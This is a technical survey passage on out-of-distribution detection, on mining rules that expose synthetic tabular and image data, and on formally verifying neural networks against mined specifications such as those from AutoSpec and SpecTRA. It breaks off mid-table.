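A detector that learns only from genuine inputs has to guess where outliers will appear. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when such a detector can succeed in principle. Earlier theory showed that no detector can separate genuine inputs from outliers perfectly if both can occupy the same region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that ruling out overlap is not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many distributions of genuine inputs,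 each leaving different places for outliers.

The problem becomes solvable under further assumptions, such as that every outlier lies more than a distance τ from every possible genuine input. A nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ can then safely accept everything within τ of a training item, and it wrongly rejects fewer and fewer genuine inputs as the sample grows. The table gives the main results, all of which assume no overlap. The last column shows whether a single sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every allowed distribution.

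| Further assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Gap of more than τ | yes | yes, if genuine inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Smooth density for genuine inputs or for outliers | yes | yes, under the same condition |
| Convex genuine region (no dents or holes) | not in two or more dimensions | no |
| Convex genuine region and a density for genuine inputs | yes | no, even in a region of limited size |

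The result for convex regions applies to boxes. If the genuine region is convex, a detector can safely accept every point between training points. But if nearly all genuine inputs lie on the edge of a disc, each new input on the edge falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones, however many there are. Requiring the inputs to have a probability density rules out this case, because an edge has no area. A box accepts its own corners as well as the whole polygon, and outliers may lie in those corners, so a box monitor can be unsafe even when the genuine region is convex.

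Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap, but they leave testing this to future work. The traffic sign benchmarks fit that explanation, since their outliers are textures, rooms and other unrelated pictures. A blue stop sign, which Kirchheim and Ortmeier use to motivate their method, is a harder case because its features may lie close to those of a real stop sign. But it breaks the rule that stop signs are red. Rules should help most with such outliers, but neither traffic sign experiment included a set of them.

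## Recognising synthetic data by the rules it breaks

A row in a generated table can have plausible values in every column and still describe something impossible, such as a parcel delivered before it was ordered. Rules mined from real data can expose such rows, much as Bach's chord transitions exposed the output of a 2018 GAN. Generators have improved since then, so recent studies are a better guide to how much mined rules still reveal. The evidence is strongest for tables because their columns often obey exact rules.

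### Language models propose rules and code tests them

Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, divide the mining between a language model, which proposes rules, and ordinary code, which tests them. They illustrate three forms of rule with online orders:

- An equation, such as subtotal = unit price × quantity.
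- A linear inequality, such as delivery time ≥ order time.
- A category rule, which lists the values that one column may take, given the values of other columns. A ZIP code allows only one state, for example, while a paid order for a digital product allows delivery by email, by download or in an app.

Category rules are broader than functional dependencies, since they can allow several values and can cover only part of a table. The mining has five steps:

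1. A program summarises each column and draws 100 rows at random. The language model receives these along with a description of the table.
2. The model proposes rules in a form that a computer can run. An equation, for instance, becomes a short Python function that returns true or false for each row.
3. A program tests each rule on the whole table. It keeps the rule if at most 0.5% of the rows to which the rule applies break it. A category rule must also apply to at least 0.5% of all rows.
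4. If a rule fails, the program returns up to 20 rows that break it, and the model has three chances to revise the rule.
5. The model gets two more rounds to look for relationships it has not yet tried, and a program removes duplicates.

On a table about news articles, the counterexamples in step 4 more than doubled the number of rules the miner kept, from 19 to 46 on average. With only one round of proposals, it kept 11.

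The model can use column names, so it does not have to search every combination of columns. Each rule also comes with a description that a person can review. But in the experiments the model had detailed descriptions of every table and column, which many real tables lack.

### Detecting altered cells

To test the miner, the researchers wrote reference rules for three tables: 12 equations for basketball statistics, 17 inequalities for features of web pages, and 13 category rules for a survey about anxiety. They gave the miner 70% of each table. From the other 30%, they took rows that satisfied all the reference rules, copied each row, and altered one cell in the copy so that it broke exactly one rule. They then checked whether the mined rules could separate the originals from the altered copies. For comparison, they also had the same language models propose rules in response to a single prompt,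 without tests or revisions.

| Rules | Language model | Single prompt: precision, recall | Full method: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.741, 0.684 | 0.911, 0.833 |
| Inequalities | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.729, 0.633 | 0.975, 0.919 |
| Equations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.950, 0.950 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.933, 0.919 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| Category rules | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.442, 0.442 | 0.974, 0.974 |
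| Category rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.442, 0.442 | 0.963, 0.963 |

The largest gain was on category rules, where precision rose from 0.442 to 0.974 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The initial low precision was probably caused by missed rules rather than false alarms. The scores are averages over the reference rules, weighted by the number of test pairs. One rule, which assigns each occupation to an occupation group, supplied 861 of the 1,950 pairs, or 44.2%. A miner that found only this rule would score 0.442 on both measures, if a test with no alarms counts as zero precision. Its accuracy would be 0.721, which is the figure the study reports.

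The single prompt therefore seems to have found only one category rule, which was easy because the researchers had derived the group column from the occupation column. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full method missed the equivalent of one small rule. The accuracy figures also imply that neither method flagged more than a handful of the unaltered rows, so testing and revision mainly helped the miner find more rules.

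The test was artificial. The researchers made every violation by changing a single cell, whereas a generator may get many cells slightly wrong. They also used only originals that satisfied all the reference rules, which left little room for false alarms. Some of the anxiety survey may itself be synthetic. According to the reference rules, nearly all of the 651 people with the highest anxiety scores had at least five drinks, at least three therapy sessions and at least 294 mg of caffeine, and real people rarely answer so uniformly.

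### Violations in generated tables

Zhao, Guan and Liu next mined rules from seven tables and counted how often the output of four generators broke them. One generator was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes each column separately and then links the columns through their correlations. The others were CTGAN, a GAN for tables; TVAE, which compresses rows into a short code and rebuilds them; and TabDDPM, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into rows step by step. These designs date from 2016 to 2023. The table gives the percentage of generated rows that broke at least one rule of each form, averaged over the four generators:

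| Real data | Category rules | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 65.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Home-equity credit | 4.0 | none mined | 58.7 |
| Basketball players | none mined | 99.9 | 8.0 |
| News articles | 20.2 | 100.0 | 42.3 |
| Steel plant | 11.7 | 98.2 | 5.7 |
| Taxi trips | 12.2 | 100.0 | none mined |
| Web pages | 2.2 | none mined | 77.8 |

On the five tables with equations, 98% to 100% of the generated rows broke at least one equation. Much of this is because the checks are so strict. One printed in the paper allows an error of only one billionth, and a generator that draws each number separately will almost never be that exact. On the steel data, 95% of TabDDPM's rows broke an equation, although its values agreed closely with the equations overall (R² of 0.951, where 1 means perfect agreement). The GAN digits were recognisable for a similar reason, since their backgrounds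 were only nearly black.

Inequalities and category rules leave more room for approximation, and the results for them vary more. TabDDPM broke category rules in only 3.1% of rows on average, compared with 36.4% for the Gaussian copula. But when TabDDPM's rows broke inequalities, they tended to do so by a wide margin. TVAE did best on that measure, so a rule that helps identify one generator's data may not help identify another's.

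An earlier comparison ranked the generators differently. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025), in *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, used a supply-chain table with about 140,000 training rows. They checked whether generated rows combined cities with countries, or products with departments, in ways that are valid in the real data:

| Generator | Checks passed |
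|---|---|
| SMOTE, which interpolates between real rows | 98% |
| GReaT, a language model that writes rows as text | 98% |
| TabSyn, a diffusion model | 72% |
| CTGAN | 39% |
| TabDDPM | 16% |

Newer generators do not always follow such rules better than older ones like SMOTE, which dates from 2002. TabDDPM came last here, though it had the fewest category violations in the 2026 study. It ran with default settings and also fitted this table poorly in other respects, so tuning may matter as much as design.

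### From one row to a whole table

A single rule can expose one generator at once and another hardly ever. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis Without Training*, give an example from the Adult census data, which record each person's education twice, as a label such as "Bachelors" and as a number of years. There are 16 labels, and each goes with exactly one number. The researchers had three trained generators produce 32,561 rows each and counted the rows in which the label and the number did not match. If violations occur independently, these rates also determine how many rows a detector needs:

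| Generator | Rows that broke the rule | Chance of a violation in 1,000 rows | Rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTreeFormer | 61.104% | almost 100% | 4 |
| TabDiff | 0.190% | 85% | about 1,600 |
| REaLTabFormer | 0.009% | 9% | about 32,500 |

The rule detects single rows from TabTreeFormer fairly well but is almost useless on single rows from the other two. When applied to a whole table, it also detects TabDiff's output if the table has a few thousand rows.

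REaLTabFormer's violation rate of 0.009% amounts to three rows. The real table has no violations in as many rows as were generated, but this difference could easily be chance: if both sources made such errors equally often, all three would be in the generated table one time in eight. Someone who knows how the census coded education can tell that these rows are impossible, but the counts alone do not show that the table is synthetic.

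The form of the rule matters too. TabTreeFormer produced 16 different pairs of label and number, as many as the real data has, but many of them were wrong. If it paired each label with a single wrong number, its output would still satisfy the functional dependency "the label fixes the number of years". To catch this error, a detector has to store the actual pairs, as a category rule does.

A real detector would check many rules at once, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The 2026 miner keeps a rule if at most 0.5% of the reference rows violate it. The web-page table had up to 31 rules, so in the worst case 15.5% of its real rows could break at least one. The actual share is probably much lower, but the study reports violations only for generated tables, with no false alarm rate for held-out real ones.

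### Classifiers trained on real and generated rows

The main alternative to mined rules is a classifier that learns from examples of both real and generated rows. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, trained several kinds on 14 public tables and on copies of them made by four generators. Each classifier judged one row at a time and had to cope with tables of different widths. Some received the row as text with its columns in random order, and others received it as scaled numbers and category codes. The table gives the best AUROC for each task, where 0.5 is guessing:

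| Generated rows | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.92 |
| TabSyn | 0.87 |
| CTGAN | 0.86 |
| TabDDPM | 0.86 |
| All four generators mixed | 0.77 |
| All four, on tables absent from training | 0.60 |

A yes-or-no rule with no false alarms has an AUROC of (1 + detection rate)/2. An equation that 98% of generated rows break would therefore score 0.99, well above any of these classifiers. The education rule would score 0.81 against TabTreeFormer but only 0.501 against TabDiff. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tables and generators, but it suggests that a rule can be much better or much worse than a classifier. A classifier's results vary less because it can combine many weak clues.

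A classifier needs generated rows to learn from, preferably from the generator it will face, while a miner needs only real rows. Those rows must come from the kind of table the miner will check, since an equation about basketball points does not apply to taxi fares. Classifiers also transfer poorly, and on tables absent from training, the best ones labelled only 52% of rows correctly, barely better than chance. For a new table, an engineer who has some real rows can simply mine new rules.

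### Detectors fitted to natural images

Photographs have no column totals to check, so image detectors look for regularities in a neural network's features. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained on natural images without labels. The detector makes 20 copies of an image, slightly altered by flipping, colour shifts and blurring, and compares the network's features for the copies with those for the original. The features of a natural photograph hardly change, because training made the network insensitive to such alterations in natural images. Those of a generated image tend to change more, so the detector flags an image if the similarity is too low.

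This amounts to a scored rule that the features of an image and its altered copies agree. Building it requires no generated images. On a benchmark with nine generators, its average AUROC was 87.13%, compared with 93.77% for a version that also trained on generated images. The first version scored 87.74% on frames from the video generator Sora, which shows that it can work on the output of a generator whose workings are unknown.

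However, the average depends heavily on the choice of network and alterations. It fell to 62.84% with the smallest DINOv2 network, and to 77.37% when rotations of up to 45 degrees replaced the usual alterations, because the network had not learned to ignore rotation.

Two detectors from 2026 also build on the idea that real images cluster together in feature space, but both train on generated images as well. In *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images*, Niu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. When they fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on one generator's output, it learned that generator's quirks and did poorly on some others, so they hid the most textured parts of each training image, where such quirks are common. This raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 98.2% on a benchmark of eight generators. On a second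 benchmark, with 19 kinds of manipulated or generated images, the detector reached 94.6%. Most of the generators in both benchmarks are several years old.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, train a small network to compress and rebuild the features of one class only, either real or generated images. The part that it fails to rebuild is

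deviation = |features − rebuilt features|.

The deviation is small for the class the network was trained on and larger for the other, just as a row that follows the usual relations stays near zero on a table's low-variance components. A classifier trained on both classes then makes the decision. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 94.15% across 15 generators but only 72.52% on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. An older detector that examines noise patterns scored 94.39% on Midjourney but did much worse on several other generators.

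Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between natural and generated images shrinks as generators improve. They support this mainly with a picture in which the features of newer generators' images lie closer to those of natural images. The detector's scores only partly support it. The detector scored 92.83% on BigGAN, an early generator, and 75.25% on DiT, a later diffusion model. But it scored 91.89% on GigaGAN, which is about as recent as DiT, so the type of generator matters as well as its age. They also show very realistic generated images whose features hardly changed, which the detector classified as natural.

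### How training reduced the frequency flaws of 2020

Once researchers publish a regularity that exposes generated data, generators can learn to follow it. In *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), Durall, Keuper and Keuper traced a common flaw in generated images to the way a generator enlarges a small image. One standard method doubles the resolution by inserting a zero after every value and relies on later layers to smooth the result. A row of pixels 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. This is a constant 2.5 plus a pattern that alternates between 2.5 and −2.5, the fastest variation a row of pixels can have.

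The same happens to any row. For N values a_j, the Fourier transform of the lengthened row at frequency k, which measures how much of the row varies at that rate, is

Σ a_j e^(−2πi·2jk/2N) = Σ a_j e^(−2πi·jk/N).

The right-hand side is the transform of the original row, and it repeats every N frequencies. The lengthened row has 2N frequencies, so it contains an unwanted second copy of the original spectrum. The small filters in most generators could not fully remove this copy. The other standard method, which fills the gaps by interpolation, has the opposite fault of leaving too little fine detail.

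To detect such images, Durall and colleagues reduced each one to a curve of its energy at each frequency and gave the curves to a simple classifier. It identified generated faces with up to 100% accuracy on public benchmarks. The same paper offered generators a remedy, a penalty for curves that differ from the average curve of real images:

total loss = usual loss + λ × frequency loss,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Together with larger filters, it greatly reduced the flaw.

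A year later Jung and Keuper (2021), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, noted that the corrected curves still did not match real ones. Curves vary between real photographs, so a generator should not push every image towards the average. They gave the GAN a second discriminator that receives only the frequency curve, which made the images harder to detect from their curves. StyleGAN2, the leading face generator of the time, had no such discriminator, and a simple classifier could still separate its faces from real ones with 98% accuracy.

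The remedy worked because the curve changes smoothly with the pixels, so training can use its gradient. The same may be true of the natural-image detectors, since their scores come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their detector against a generator trained to keep the features of an image and its altered copies similar.

### Enforcing known rules on a table

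Training a generator to follow a rule may leave some violations, but other methods can remove them all. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) describes constrained generators, which build user-supplied rules into the model. In medical records, for example, a patient's lowest haemoglobin level must not exceed the highest. An extra layer in the network guarantees that every row satisfies such rules. The layer is differentiable, so the generator can train with it in place.

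A generator can also be an ordinary program. In GenScript, built by Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, a language model infers rules from a statistical summary of a table and then writes code that produces rows. The code calculates any value that a rule fixes and discards rows that break other kinds of rule. None of GenScript's 32,561 rows broke the education rule. But data that obey every known rule can still be unrealistic in other ways. On all four tables in the test, GenScript reproduced the correlations between columns less well than any of the three trained generators. A classifier trained on its data about forest types did worse than guessing when tested on real data.

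Zhao, Guan and Liu repair finished tables, so their method works with any generator, even one that they cannot retrain:

1. For a broken category rule, the program replaces the dependent value with an allowed one, chosen about as often as it occurs in similar real rows.
2. For a broken equation, it recalculates one column from the others. It chooses the columns and the order of repairs to keep each column's distribution close to the real one, and then locks the columns involved.
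3. For broken inequalities, it makes the smallest possible change to the remaining numerical columns that satisfies all the inequalities at once.

The order of the steps matters because the rules share columns. When the researchers reversed steps 2 and 3 on the basketball data, the tables still broke inequalities in 24 of 36 trials.

After repair in the proper order, no measured violations remained in any of the seven tables. To see whether the data were still useful, the researchers trained a prediction model on each generated table and tested it on real data. On average, repair improved the score on four tables and lowered it by at most 0.042 on the other three. The largest gain was on the steel data, from 0.486 to 0.976, mostly because the Gaussian copula's raw output there was so poor. Repair changed the distributions of single columns only a little.

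Some scores fell by more than the average. The score for CTGAN's basketball data fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and the score for TabDDPM's flight data fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Repair may therefore damage relationships that no rule describes, and a trained classifier could detect that damage. The study did not test this.

### Secret rules and rules that are hard to learn

If generators can enforce known rules, defenders might keep theirs secret. An attacker who does not know a rule cannot repair violations of it, and there are many possible rules. On the news data, the miner found from 0 to 17 inequalities, depending on which 70% of the rows it received. A defender's rules may therefore differ from an attacker's even if both use the same miner. The repaired tables had no violations of the rules that guided the repair, but they might have broken rules from another run.

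However, the miner found four equations in the news data every time. Anyone who trains a generator needs real data of the same kind and can mine the same equations from it. Exact equations expose almost every unrepaired row, but they are also the rules an attacker is most likely to find. Secrecy protects weaker rules better, although they catch fewer rows.

Another option for an attacker who can submit rows to a secret detector is to generate many rows and keep the ones that pass. If 98.2% of rows break an equation, this takes about 56 attempts for each usable row. If practically every row breaks one, it is hopeless. Keeping only the rows that pass can also distort the data. Secrecy can thus make an attack harder, but it also prevents honest users from checking why the detector rejected their data.

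As a defence, Valle and colleagues proposed in 2018 using rules that are easy to mine but hard to differentiate. The repair method largely defeats this defence for tables because it needs no gradient. An equation check that returns only true or false provides no gradient for training, but a program can satisfy the equation with one calculation.

A rule is more useful for recognising synthetic data when rows that break it are hard to correct, even for someone who knows the rule. Correcting a row to satisfy a single equation is easy, but satisfying a dozen equations and inequalities that share columns takes careful planning and may damage the data. A digital signature is easy to check and practically impossible to forge, but somebody has to attach it when the data are recorded, so a miner cannot discover one in old data.

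### Telling synthesis from ordinary error

Real data break rules too. The home-equity table originally contained 787 rows, about 8% of those that weren't entirely empty, in which an applicant's total number of credit accounts was smaller than one of its parts. Zhao, Guan and Liu removed these 787 rows before mining, so their rules describe a cleaner table than a detector would be run on in practice.

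In TabDDPM's version of this table, 31% of rows broke at least one mined inequality. Suppose a detector flags 31% of synthetic rows and 8% of genuine ones. If only 1% of the rows are synthetic, about 4% of the rows it flags are synthetic, so a violation is much more likely to come from a mistake in the records than from a generator.

The pattern of violations can help to distinguish synthetic data from real data that contains errors. In the steel data, the researchers removed 47 rows in which the recorded carbon dioxide emissions were zero although the plant was using electricity. All 47 came from a period of about 12 hours on one day, which suggests a faulty sensor or a gap in the recording. A generator that draws rows independently would scatter its errors over the whole table. The size of the errors is another clue. A typing mistake usually makes a few rows badly wrong, whereas TabDDPM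 made almost all of its steel rows slightly wrong.

Rounding can produce that second pattern in real data. Suppose a basketball player makes 5.02 of 10.3 attempted shots, and a website rounds the success rate from 0.48738 to 0.487. Multiplying 0.487 by 10.3 gives about 5.016 instead of 5.02, so the row fails a check that allows an error of one billionth. Nearly every row of that real table would fail for the same reason. A detector therefore needs a tolerance that suits the precision of the data, which an engineer can set using held-out real data in the same format.

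A table with no violations can also be suspicious. If about 8% of raw credit records break a rule, a supposedly raw table of 10,000 records with no violations is probably not raw. A generator that enforces the rule may have produced it, or someone may have cleaned a real table, as the researchers did here.

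## Proving that a neural network obeys mined rules

A run-time monitor checks a mined rule on one input at a time. A verifier can instead try to prove in advance that a network obeys the rule on every input the rule covers. The value of such a proof depends heavily on where the rule came from.

### From a mined rule to a proof task

Most rules that people give to a neural network verifier have the form "for every input in this region, the output lies in that range". For a network that predicts the speed of a mobile connection, a mined rule might be "if each of the last four readings was between 20% and 30% of the maximum speed, the prediction is between 10% and 40%". The limits on the four readings form a four-dimensional box. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes a linking rule like this one as P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where f is the network, P describes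 the region and Q describes the allowed outputs.

The verifier tries to find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q, or to prove that none exists. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these programs, uses rule files that describe the counterexample directly, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task has a time limit, so the verifier may return no answer.

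The file format restricts which mined rules a verifier can take. Until 2026, the competition's format could not express a rule that runs the same network on two inputs, such as "a higher income never lowers the amount offered". Output limits that depend on the input were also hard to express. One benchmark works around this with extra connections that copy the network's inputs to its output. A version of the format released in 2026 allows rules that use several networks or nonlinear arithmetic.

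### How a verifier bounds a small network

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. Take a network with one input x, two such neurons and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 2), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose the mined rule is "if x is between 0 and 4, y is at most 1.2". A verifier can try to prove it in three stages, each more precise than the last.

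1. It computes a separate range for each neuron. Over this region h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is too loose because h₁ reaches 3 only at x = 4, where h₂ is 2.
2. It bounds each neuron by a straight line in x, which keeps track of how the neurons vary together. Here h₁ is never above 0.75x, and h₂ is never below 0.75(x − 2). Subtracting gives y ≤ 0.75x − 0.75(x − 2) = 1.5, which is still above 1.2.
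3. It splits the region according to whether the first neuron is on. If x is at most 1, both neurons are off and y is 0. If x is at least 1, h₁ is exactly x − 1 and h₂ is at least x − 2, so y is at most 1. The rule holds in both cases.

If the rule had been "y is at most 0.9", the verifier could have disproved it with x = 2, where y is 1.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as the state of the art. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, runs it on graphics processors. The program automatically tunes the slopes of the lines to improve the bounds. The example used a slope of 0.75 for h₂ for the same reason, since any other slope would have given a worse bound.

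Splitting makes verification slow. Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an exact answer is possible when the network and the rule consist of linear pieces, as they do here, but in practice verifiers often use approximate bounds to save time.

Many verifiers analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers when they run a network. An input very close to the limit of a rule may therefore break it on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the competition began checking counterexamples in a fixed software environment. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle such borderline cases in general.

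### AutoSpec: boxes from labelled data

*AutoSpec* mines rules in exactly the form that verifiers handle best, a box of inputs and a range of outputs. It starts from labelled data and works as follows:

1. It trains a decision tree in which each branch compares one input with a threshold.
2. It turns each path through the tree into a box, such as "x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7".
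3. It sets the allowed output for each box. If the labels are categories, this is the most common label in the box. If they are numbers, it is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation.
4. It discards any rule whose output range is too wide, which in the experiments meant more than 20% of the full range.

The range in step 3 is narrow. If the numbers in a box are normally distributed, only about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so nearly a third of the examples break the rule mined from them.

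The experiments compared the tree with two simpler ways of drawing boxes: a regular grid with ten intervals per input, and a box around each cluster of similar items. The four datasets were points on an artificial spiral, speed readings from a mobile network, internet traffic records that included attacks, and radio signals from which a program must identify the transmitting beam. Precision is the share of covered items whose labels agree with the rules. Recall is the number of items that agree with the rules, divided by the sum of that number and the number of items no rule covers. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and all scores are percentages.

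| Task | Inputs | Grid: F1 | Clusters: F1 | AutoSpec: F1 | AutoSpec: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2 | 96.9 | 90.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Throughput (speed) prediction | 4 | 87.2 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | timed out | 93.7 | 99.98 | 99.96 |
| Beam management | 4,096 | timed out | 16.7 | 60.4 | 43.2 |

AutoSpec's recall was at least 99.97% on every task. The method almost guarantees this, because the branches of a decision tree divide up the whole input space, so every item falls into some box unless step 4 has removed it. The F1 score therefore depends almost entirely on precision, which is roughly the tree's accuracy as a predictor.

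The paper reports that AutoSpec's F1 score was on average 68% higher than the next-best algorithm's. Nearly all of this gain comes from beam management, where it scored 60.4 against 16.7. On throughput prediction, the plain grid did better than the tree.

The comparison with experts covers only throughput prediction, because the experts could not write rules for tasks with 78 or 4,096 inputs. Their rules continue a trend. For example, if the last four readings, on a scale from 0 to 9, were 0, 2, 4 and 6, the next should be 8. These rules had a precision of 89.6%, well above AutoSpec's 71.9%, but a recall of only 38.9%. AutoSpec had a higher F1 score, 83.6 against 54.2, because its rules covered more cases, despite their lower precision. The two precision figures also cover different cases, since the experts wrote rules only for steady trends, which may be easier to predict.

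### What AutoSpec's certificate measures

AutoSpec gives each rule a certificate, which is a lower limit on the rule's true accuracy at 95% confidence. The limit is the accuracy observed in the data minus Hoeffding's margin, which is 0.55 percentage points for 50,000 items. Two choices make the certificate much weaker than it appears.

AutoSpec computes the accuracy on the same data it mined the rules from, but the margin holds only for rules fixed in advance.

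The other is the definition of an error, which covers only items that lie inside the box and have a label outside the allowed range. Every item outside the box therefore counts as correct. Suppose a box contains 100 of 50,000 items, and all 100 break the rule. The rule is wrong every time it applies, but its measured accuracy is 49,900/50,000, or 99.8%, and its certificate guarantees at least 99.25%.

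This explains the results for beam management. The rules were wrong for 25,550 of 45,000 new items (57%), yet every rule passed the test of whether its certificate held on new data. With 1,000 boxes of equal size, each rule would be wrong on only about 0.06% of all items, well within this dataset's margin of about 0.4 percentage points, so every rule would pass.

A more useful certificate would count only new items that fall inside the box, so its margin would depend on how many there are. With 100 such items, the margin is 12 percentage points, and it would have to be wider to cover many rules at once. Trees with many small boxes would therefore need far more data to certify.

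### SpecTRA: rules from trusted algorithms

The decisions of older programs can also supply rules. Neural networks now perform some jobs inside computer systems that hand-written algorithms did reliably for years. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, mine rules from the recorded decisions of these algorithms. Their program, SpecTRA, does not need the algorithms' source code:

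1. It cuts the space of inputs into equal cells and keeps those in which every algorithm has made enough decisions.
2. For each cell, it lists all the outputs that any of the algorithms chose there. It discards the cell if the list contains every possible output, because such a rule would forbid nothing.
3. It groups nearby cells whose outputs fit within the same small set and draws the smallest box around each group. The rule for that box allows every output listed for its cells.

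The researchers applied this method to Pensieve, a network that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. It has six quality levels, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). SpecTRA produced 30 rules from two older algorithms, one guided by how much video is in the buffer and one that plans ahead. Under one rule, if the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow, the quality must be 300 or 750 kbps.

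These rules apply far more often than earlier ones written by experts. In new recordings, they covered 96% of the buffer-based algorithm's decisions and 59% of the planning algorithm's, while the experts' rules covered 1% and 7%. The hand-written rules from the 2023 verification competition covered none of the decisions. However, the planning algorithm broke the mined rules in 13% of the cases they covered, even though the rules were mined partly from its own behaviour. This is probably because a box drawn around a group of cells also contains cells that the miner left out.

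Chaudhary and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on three sizes of Pensieve, allowing ten minutes for each rule. The last column gives the share of covered test cases in which the network obeyed the rules.

| Network | Rules proved | Rules disproved | Timed out | Obeyed in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The networks obeyed the rules more consistently than the planning algorithm did, yet the verifier disproved most of the rules. A single input that breaks a rule anywhere in a box disproves it, however rare that input is. The rules also mention only some of the network's inputs, and the verifier could set each of the others to any value within its recorded range. Some counterexamples may therefore combine values that never occur together.

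A separate search for counterexamples found two easily recognised faults. In one, the large network chose the lowest quality although the buffer was well filled and only the latest download had been slow. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 1,850 kbps. In the other, the network chose the highest quality although the buffer held a single piece of video and the previous download had been slow. This could interrupt the video, and the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps.

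SpecTRA was less successful with Aurora, a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data. The one rule it mined requires the sending rate to change, either up or down, everywhere within a large box of conditions. The verifier timed out on all three versions of Aurora. A network that obeyed this rule would also control congestion poorly. The network's output varies continuously, so if it raised the rate at one point in the box and lowered it at another, it would leave the rate unchanged somewhere in between, which breaks the rule. It could obey the rule only by raising the rate throughout the box or lowering it throughout.

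### Activation patterns as specifications

A box of pixel values describes a class of images poorly, so researchers usually prove robustness around single labelled images instead. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows that on the MNIST digits, proofs around the training images cover none of the test images if they use the limits from the 2021 verification competition. The competition allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. Proofs for larger regions soon fail, because those regions contain altered images that the network misclassifies.

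Geng and colleagues describe a class by the network's neurons instead. For a chosen share δ, such as 99%, their rule for mining an activation pattern is:

- If a neuron is on for at least δ of the training images in the class, the pattern requires it to be on.
- If it is off for at least δ of them, the pattern requires it to be off.
- Otherwise, the pattern ignores it.

In a small example with six neurons, eight points of one class produce the states on, off, off, on, off, on. Two other points differ only in that the second neuron is on. With δ = 99%, the pattern is on, ignored, off, on, off, on. The task is then to prove that every input matching the pattern for class 1 gets the answer 1.

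Lowering δ makes a pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify for it. Adding up the results for the ten digits, with 10,000 test images in all, shows the effect:

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 208 |
| 99% | 78% | 24 |
| 95% | 29% | 1 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |

With δ = 99%, a verifier called Marabou proved the rule for digit 1 over the entire input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, which is the 84% that the paper's abstract reports for MNIST. The proof is feasible partly because the pattern specifies whether each of hundreds of neurons is on or off, so the verifier has much less splitting to do. It can replace each of those neurons with an exact line, as it did with the first neuron in the two-neuron example.

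On the CIFAR10 photographs, the researchers combined patterns with limits on how far each pixel could change. They chose seven images around which the network was known to make mistakes. With the strictest patterns, they proved three of the seven safe for changes ten times as large as before. Each proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong answers.

### The search for smaller patterns

Many neurons in such a pattern turn out to be unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no further neuron can be dropped. Their basic method tells the pattern to ignore one more neuron, runs the verifier again, and restores the neuron if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. Two faster methods drop random groups of neurons or use misclassified images to guess which neurons matter. For the digit 0, the results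 were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier runs | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
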